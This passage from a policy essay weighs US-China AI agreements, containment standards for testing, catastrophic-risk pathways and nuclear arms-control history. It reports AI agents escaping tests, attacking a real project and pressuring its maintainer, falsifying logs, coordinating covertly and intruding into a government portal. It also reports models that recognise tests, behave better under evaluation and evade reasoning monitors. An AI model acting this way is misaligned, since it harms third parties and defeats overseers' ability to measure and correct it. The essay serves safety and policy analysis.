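Bucknall and colleagues then weigh these risks in four areas of research. They judge verification methods and written protocols to be easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier mainly because of elicitation, the craft of getting a model to perform at its best. Elicitation techniques can also improve the product. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later wrote the phrase into the standing instructions of some models. Developers can also use a good test of a dangerous skill as a target for training.

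These are informed judgments that nobody has checked against an actual exchange, and the paper dates from April 2025, before agents had broken out of a test on the scale seen in July. Its category of "evaluations" is also too broad here. It covers both methods for getting a model to write better attack code, which are sensitive, and methods for keeping a model inside its sandbox, which are much closer to a lock on a warhead because they protect others without making the recipient's model more capable. Most of what is needed to share these containment methods could also be written down.

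Sharing containment knowledge would probably let a rival run dangerous tests more safely and therefore run more of them, as was true of the locks. But Chinese laboratories will test powerful agents whatever Washington does, and an agent that escapes in Shanghai can reach a server in Ohio. A more practical worry is that a detailed description of a sandbox would help a hacker, or a model trained on the description, find the way out. Bucknall and colleagues suggest phrasing protocols as outcomes instead of actions, which would mostly avoid this problem. For example, a protocol could require that "no agent under test can send data outside the test network" without revealing how a laboratory achieves this.

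Rivals have run joint tests when the measurement was narrow enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site to show that they could check a limit on the size of tests. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory, countries could use only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The equivalent for AI would be a test that both sides had inspected beforehand and that returned a single agreed answer. Nobody has built one that both sides trust, though Bucknall and colleagues cite early work on testing environments that keep the questions private.

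American and Chinese scientists also share a lot without any formal agreement. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more joint papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

### What a test cannot show

Even a test that both governments trusted could miss the behaviour they feared, partly because some failures are rare. If an agent does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. A test with 30,000 agents would produce the failure about three times, but if the sandbox leaks, these would be real attacks.

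A more troubling reason is that models increasingly recognise tests, and may behave better during them than they otherwise would. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the test results released with the model in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

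Let m be the share of ordinary tasks on which a model misbehaves, and r the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, testers will measure

m × (1 − r)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises half of its tests, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 5%. If the next version recognises 80% of tests and is otherwise unchanged, the measured rate falls to 2%, and the developer appears to have removed more than half of the problem. OpenAI also reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. That may be a real improvement, but the score alone isn't enough to tell. A government reading a rival's test results would know even less than the developer about how often the model recognised the tests.

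Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to detect. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. The testers had left internet access on and turned the model's cyber safeguards off. AISI said that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when AISI staff replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rate may not show how they would behave outside a test.

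The testers' choices were understandable. They turn safeguards off to learn what a model could do for someone who had got past them. They may leave a connection on because a sealed sandbox with invented companies looks fake, and a test reveals little if the model notices. Realism and containment conflict, and the conflict gets worse as models become better at spotting a fake and more dangerous when they reach real systems. Even a body as specialised as AISI misjudged the balance, which suggests that less experienced testers will too.

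A joint test between rivals would make such an accident worse. If an American model escaped from a shared test and attacked a Chinese ministry, each government would have to work out whether the other's staff had tampered with the sandbox. For now, rivals have better reason to help each other test safely than to test together.

### A minimum worth exchanging

The two governments should start with standards for containing models under test. These fall under "best practices for evaluating and testing", so the governments would not need to widen the agenda. The failures of 2026 suggest most of what the standards should cover.

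| Rule | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| An agent under test cannot reach any computer outside the test network | A model in the British test attacked a real project |
| Agents cannot contact one another unless the test requires it | About 1,200 OpenAI agents found each other on a message board |
| The system records actions where the agents cannot alter them | Some of those agents falsified their records |
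| Somebody, or a separate program, watches during the run and can stop it | OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal |
| Testers confirm that every task has a solution | Impossible tasks set OpenAI's agents looking for ways to cheat |

Some tests will need an exception to the first rule, because testing how an agent behaves on the open internet requires connecting it. For those, the exchange could borrow from a 1988 US–Soviet agreement under which each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch. A laboratory about to run a large cyber test with a live connection would tell its government, which would send the other side the dates and the network addresses the agents would use. If strange traffic then arrived from one of those addresses, the other side would have a reason to call before assuming an attack. The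 notice would reveal the test but very little about the model. A government could try to disguise a real attack as a test, but it would have to disclose the source addresses in advance.

The two sides could also share what they know about test recognition: how they estimate r, which features give a test away, and how far scores fall when they remove those features. This is the least comfortable item on the list, because a developer could use the same knowledge to train a model to look good on tests. But both governments depend on their own companies' results, and neither can interpret them properly without an estimate of r.

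The exchange should exclude techniques for eliciting dangerous skills from models, test questions about weapons and hacking, and the scores of unreleased models. A request for any of these would probably end it at the first meeting.

Under these limits, each country could test the same open-weight model on its own premises, using an agreed set of harmless questions, and the two could then compare scores and procedures, as the network did in its pilot. Both sides could download the model, so neither would have to hand anything over. If the scores disagreed, the testers would learn why before either country relied on the other's results for anything important.

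Containment standards would also depend on laboratories following them, since companies run most of the tests. Washington could write the standards into its pre-release framework, but it would have to apply them from the first test of a new model, including prototypes, because the last 30 days before release would be too late.

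## How much catastrophic risk these measures would remove

Better containment would prevent some accidents during testing, but a catastrophe could also begin with a terrorist, a misread warning or a deliberate attack. The amount of risk that narrow agreements would remove depends on which of these dangers they address and how much each contributes to the total risk.

### Four ways AI could cause a catastrophe

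Most of the scenarios that worry governments and researchers fall into four groups.

- Escalation by mistake: a government takes an accident, a false warning or a stray AI agent for an attack and answers with force.
- Misuse by non-state actors: a terrorist or criminal group uses AI to make a pathogen, say, or to shut down a power grid.
- Loss of control: AI systems act against the intentions of the people who built them, and nobody can stop them.
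- War or seizure of power with AI: a government uses AI to attack or dominate other countries, or a small group uses it to take over its own.

These pathways overlap. If an agent escapes from an American laboratory and enters a Chinese command network, that is a loss of control. It also becomes escalation by mistake if Beijing thinks Washington sent the agent.

Narrow agreements are most useful for preventing accidental escalation. A pledge to keep launch decisions in human hands means that a person would assess a false warning before any missile is fired. An incident alert gives that person an innocent explanation for the warning, and notice of a risky test provides the explanation in advance. A ban on AI attacks against the other side's nuclear command systems, which the American and Chinese experts proposed in September, would remove one cause of alarm.

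But the launch pledge covers only one step of the command chain, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep it. The Soviet "dead hand" is a precedent for automating launches, and automation might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground. They add that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. An incident channel wouldn't help, because a rival that hacked them on purpose would have no reason to send an alert.

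Misuse depends on who can get hold of a capable model. A limit on publishing the weights of dangerous models would help directly, and shared evaluation would help governments decide which models are dangerous. An alert could warn the other side that somebody had stolen a model. But a terrorist group needs only one source, so a limit is only as effective as the rules in the most permissive country that can build such a model. Politics is another obstacle. MacCarthy and Schonander list weapons-related misuse among the subjects the two governments should discuss, but advise leaving open-source policy out of the talks. That may be wise diplomacy, but it would exclude the limit on publishing weights, which would do the most against misuse.

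These measures would do much less to prevent loss of control. Keeping AI out of launch decisions would safeguard one kind of weapon, but a system that had escaped its developers could do harm in many other ways. An incident alert would arrive after the escape. Containment standards would make tests safer, though a model that recognises a test may behave well until its developer deploys it.

A limit on training could do much more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which an AI system escapes and copies itself to many rented servers, and governments manage to delete every copy. Ideally they would then stop development, but the United States and China each worry that the other will keep racing, so they agree to restrict the size of new training runs and use the time for safety work. A milder escape in 2026 did not lead to any such agreement.

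*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a less drastic option, in which states could agree on what safe development requires without limiting how capable a model may be. If breaking those rules hurt a developer more than following them, careful developers would have a competitive advantage instead of a handicap. Such an agreement would address loss of control more directly than an alert system, but it depends on enforcement, which the exchange of "best practices" that Bessent described does not include.

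None of the measures does much to prevent a deliberate war. A person would give the order, which the pledge allows, and incident alerts deal with accidents. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could go to war with each believing it would win. Exchanging detailed test results might reduce that uncertainty, but neither side will share them.

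| Pathway | Pledge on nuclear launch | Incident notification | Limits on training or deployment | Shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation by mistake | Keeps a person between a warning and a launch | Offers an innocent explanation, if the sender knows of the incident | Could ban AI attacks on command systems | Could give notice of risky tests |
| Misuse by non-state actors | No effect | Could warn of a stolen model | Could keep dangerous weights unpublished | Could find dangerous skills before release |
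| Loss of control | Keeps AI away from one kind of weapon | Comes after the escape | Strong if it covers training, weak if it covers only release | Safer tests, but misses what models hide |
| War or seizure of power | No effect, since a person gives the order | No effect | Strong only with verified limits on capability | Little effect without sharing results |

### An illustrative sum

Suppose a near-miss produces the mildest version of all four measures: a launch pledge, an incident channel, some limit on releasing dangerous models, and an exchange of testing methods. Neither government limits training. Let s be the share of total catastrophic risk that comes from each pathway, and r the fraction of that pathway's risk that the package removes. As long as the risks are small enough to add together, the package removes

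s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + s₄r₄

of the total. In the threshold rule, this total is e, the share of the danger that a measure removes.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. In this illustration, the package removes 40% of the risk of escalation by mistake, 15% of the risk of misuse, 5% of the risk of loss of control, and none of the risk of war or seizure of power. The 40% may be generous, because if each of the five steps between an AI incident and a proper response worked 80% of the time, only about a third of incidents would get one, although the launch pledge would still help with the rest.

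The two sets of shares represent the views of two people, one who thinks loss of control makes up half of the risk and one who thinks escalation by mistake does.

| Pathway | Reduction | Share, if loss of control dominates | Risk removed | Share, if escalation dominates | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation by mistake | 40% | 10% | 4.0% | 50% | 20.0% |
| Misuse by non-state actors | 15% | 20% | 3.0% | 30% | 4.5% |
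| Loss of control | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| War or seizure of power | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | 9.5% | 100% | 25.0% |

The same package removes 9.5% of the risk by one person's estimate and 25% by the other's, though they agree completely about how well each measure works. Much of the argument over narrow agreements may therefore be about the shares.

The shares also determine which improvements matter most. If loss of control dominates, raising the reduction there from 5% to 10% adds 2.5 percentage points to the total reduction. The measures against escalation would have to go from 40% to 65% effective to add as much. Even a hotline that prevented every mistaken escalation would remove only 10% of the total risk.

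A 9.5% reduction in catastrophic risk is still worth having. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), a top safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at 10%. If total catastrophic risk were that high, the package would cut it to about 9%, a large benefit for measures that cost governments almost nothing.

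But this calculation assumes that the agreements have no side effects. Suppose they reassure people, so that laboratories race a little faster and officials watch them less closely, and the remaining risk of loss of control rises by 20%. Where loss of control dominates, that remaining risk is 47.5% of the original total, so the rise adds 9.5 percentage points and cancels the whole gain. If faster racing also makes war or a seizure of power more likely, a 14% rise in both these risks and loss of control is enough to cancel it. Where escalation dominates, the 20% rise in loss of control reduces the gain by 1.9 points, to 23.1%. In that case, loss of control would have to become more than three times as likely before the package did net harm.

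The side effect could also reduce risk. Each alert would remind officials that AI systems get out of hand, and officials who receive several alerts a year may regulate more strictly than those who hear of one in the newspapers. If that cut the remaining risk of loss of control by 20%, the package would remove 19% of the total risk instead of 9.5%. Whether the side effect raises or lowers risk matters more than the exact values of the 40% and 15% figures, and nobody knows which it would do for AI. The 1963 agreements offer some evidence from another technology.

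### Fallout, tests and warheads after 1963

The 1963 test ban nearly ended the problem that had made it popular, radioactive fallout. UNSCEAR's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), a report by the United Nations committee that studies radiation, estimates that the average annual dose worldwide from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and had fallen below 0.006 by the 1990s, a drop of about 95%. The dose peaked in the year of the treaty because the largest burst of testing had come in 1961 and 1962, and much of the debris took months or years to come down. Radioactive caesium in daily diets peaked a year later, in 1964, and had dropped sharply by 1967, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

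Without a ban, atmospheric testing would probably have continued and kept the radiation dose up. France and China, which had not signed, together exploded another 69 bombs in the atmosphere, the last in 1980.

The treaty did benefit health, particularly near the test sites. Around the Nevada site, 180,000 people received an average of 2.8 millisieverts from the tests there, and the worst affected received 60 to 90. For most of the world, the dose was small compared with the roughly 2.4 millisieverts that the average person receives from natural sources every year. The main danger of nuclear weapons was always nuclear war rather than fallout from tests, and the treaty's effect on the risk of war is much harder to find.

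Nuclear testing continued. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives totals, and a SIPRI table in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) breaks testing down by year and type.

| | Up to the end of 1963 | After 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | 434 | 0 |
| American and Soviet tests underground | 134 | 1,177 |
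| All American and Soviet tests | 568 | 1,177 |

The two superpowers carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, though over a longer period. They averaged roughly 41 tests a year from 1964 to 1992, against 31 a year up to 1963. These averages are limited evidence against the treaty, because the early years had very few tests and the annual total never again reached the 175 of 1962. But the ban clearly did not stop either government from developing new warheads.

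The Soviet Union moved its testing underground much more abruptly than the United States, which had already moved most of its tests there by 1962. The Soviet Union carried out only two underground tests before the treaty and 494 after it. The treaty didn't keep nuclear weapons from spreading either. India, which had joined it, tested its first device underground in 1974.

Arsenals kept growing as well. The NNSA, which maintains American warheads, counts 25,540 in 1962, 28,133 in 1963 and a peak of 31,255 in 1967. Only outside estimates exist for the Soviet arsenal. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen's figures, in CNDP India's *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*, rise from 3,322 warheads in 1962 to 4,238 in 1963 and 45,000 in 1986. *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now* (Vaynman and Williams, 2005) gives a lower peak of just over 40,700. On either estimate, the two countries together had about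 twice as many warheads in 1986 as when they signed the treaty.

The nuclear record contains no obvious sign that the 1963 agreements made either side race harder, which is one worry about narrow agreements. The Soviet Union added an estimated 920 warheads in 1963, 980 in 1964 and 910 in 1965, so its build-up continued at about the same pace after the treaty. This is weak evidence, because the estimators had little information and may have smoothed the yearly figures. The American build-up slowed and then stopped over the next four years.

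The American movement against the bomb, which many people had joined out of fear of fallout, shrank in the years after the treaty even though the arsenals were still growing. This is more evidence of relaxed vigilance, although the treaty was not the only cause, since the war in Vietnam also drew away many activists. Still, the Western officials who warned in the 1950s against comforting the public with illusions of progress seem to have been partly right.

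The large reductions came when the rivalry eased. The American stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in late 1989, around the fall of the Berlin Wall, to 10,979 in 1994. Vaynman and Williams give some of the credit for the decline to treaties, which limited the number of deployed warheads. However, arms control agreements had traditionally not required anyone to destroy a warhead (Kristensen and Norris, 2013, *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*). Governments went further than they had promised because they no longer expected to fight each other.

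Warhead numbers are also a limited measure of risk, because they indicate something about how bad a war would be but rather little about how likely it is. Two countries with 60,000 warheads and a reliable way to explain accidents might be safer than two countries with 6,000 warheads and no reliable way to do so. So the growth of the arsenals does not show that the hotline failed.

### The hotline in 1967

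The hotline was first seriously tested on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message that morning, and he and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages over the following six days.

The most useful of these messages concerned an accident. On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the coast of Sinai and killed 34 of its crew. The United States sent planes from its aircraft carriers towards the ship. Soviet vessels were following the American fleet, and their crews could have thought the United States was joining the war against Egypt, a Soviet ally. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where the planes were going and why, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to the Egyptian president. When an American plane strayed over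 Soviet territory in October 1962, nobody had been able to explain it to Moscow that quickly.

Two days later Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson ordered the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A ceasefire took hold the same day. The threat may have made the crisis worse, or the speed of the exchange may have helped both leaders see how serious it was and press their allies to stop.

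Nobody can know whether a larger war would have followed without the hotline, since the two governments might have explained the planes through their embassies in time. But the episode fits the case for a hotline well, because a quick message removed one possible misunderstanding between superpowers that were still rivals and were arming opposite sides in the war.

The record after 1967 is more mixed. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, the government that had the embarrassing accident apparently did not use its working hotline to warn its rival. Leaders used the hotline when a war was already under way and the other side could see forces moving. That is a reason to expect an AI channel to help more during an open crisis than as a routine warning system, which is mainly how Bessent described it.

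It is uncertain whether the United States and China would use a hotline even in a crisis. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the Hainan collision in 2001. A call on the link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice. The new channel would have to work very differently, because an AI agent can do a lot in that time.

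### Whether narrow agreements treat only the symptoms

Critics mainly object that narrow agreements do not address the AI race. Rendall and colleagues argue that the race is dangerous in three ways: the United States might lose it, it could cause a war, and it could end with AI systems that nobody controls. They accept modest cooperation and want the United States to improve safety both by itself and with others. But in their account, the pressure to win the race produces the other dangers. It encourages militaries to automate, leaves each side unsure of the balance of power, and rewards laboratories that cut corners on safety. An agreement that leaves this pressure in place has to deal with its effects one at a time.

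Rendall and colleagues add that a race can cause a war even if the worst fears behind it are wrong. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence, which would leave the enemy unable to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat even a very capable AI. Rendall and colleagues answer that a government that believed in the danger might still be quick to attack.

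Hyams (2026) made a more political version of the complaint in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, just before the September summit. Hyams, a former head of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a group that funds candidates who support AI guardrails. He thinks the danger is the drive to develop AI as fast as possible, and that both countries should treat safety as a shared priority instead of competing for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think humanity is unlikely to reduce catastrophic risk substantially without international coordination, because a race may be hard to avoid without it.

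Defenders of narrow agreements mostly don't deny any of this. They doubt that anyone can stop the race, so they compare a hotline with no agreement at all, while critics compare it with a slowdown. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters to their competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), published by the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the two countries can still make the race safer. The United States has an interest in this even without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down.

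Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, go further and treat narrowness as a strength. They draw on the talks about encounters at sea that the American and Chinese militaries have held under a 1998 agreement. In their reading, such talks last when they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. They want the channels in place before a crisis, because governments are unlikely to build them well during one. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise prefer a modest exchange between technical experts to anything resembling arms control.

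A simple model shows how critics and defenders could both be right about escalation by mistake. Let N be the number of serious AI incidents a year that affect a rival country, and q the chance that the rival misreads a given incident and escalates. When q is small, the yearly risk is roughly N × q. Critics focus on N, which grows as laboratories run more agents with less supervision, while defenders focus on q, which a good channel would lower.

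If the agreements cut q by 40% and N doubles every year, the risk returns to its old level after about nine months, when there are 1.67 times as many incidents. The agreements would therefore delay the rise in risk by nine months, but without them the risk would be 67% higher at that point and at every point afterwards. Misreading is itself a cause of war, so preventing it removes some of the underlying danger, but the risk will return to its old level unless somebody also slows the growth of N.

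The same defence is much weaker for loss of control. There the incident itself is the danger, and explaining it to a rival doesn't bring the system back under control. Someone who expects the catastrophe to start with a model that deceives its developers has good reason to think an incident channel doesn't address the cause.

Measures also differ in how quickly they go out of date. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, recommends the 1963 and 1971 agreements as templates and warns that measures aimed only at current capabilities would stay relevant for a few months at most. A message channel can stay useful through many generations of AI models, but an agreed list of dangerous skills or a set of tests cannot. This favours channels, although they do the least to reduce risk from the pathway that is changing fastest.

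The worry about relaxed vigilance is more concrete than it was in the summer. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was also easing off. ABC News reports both decisions alongside growing public concern about catastrophic risk. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Fear of an accident was therefore slowing two leading laboratories a little, while fear of China was pushing them to continue. A summit agreement that calmed the public without easing the rivalry would weaken the pressure to slow down and leave the pressure to continue unchanged. Governments could reduce this risk with little effort by publishing a short account of every alert once the danger had passed, since incidents they discuss only with each other do nothing to keep the public vigilant.

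*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a hypothetical path to strong limits that begins with small steps, such as a joint promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The nuclear record gives mixed evidence on whether narrow agreements help or hinder later ones. The hotline led to the 1971 agreement on accidents. The test ban was followed by a treaty against all nuclear explosions, but that treaty did not open for signature until 1996, after the Cold War had ended and the superpowers had carried out the 1,177 further tests. It has still not entered into force because it lacks ratification from nine required states, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.
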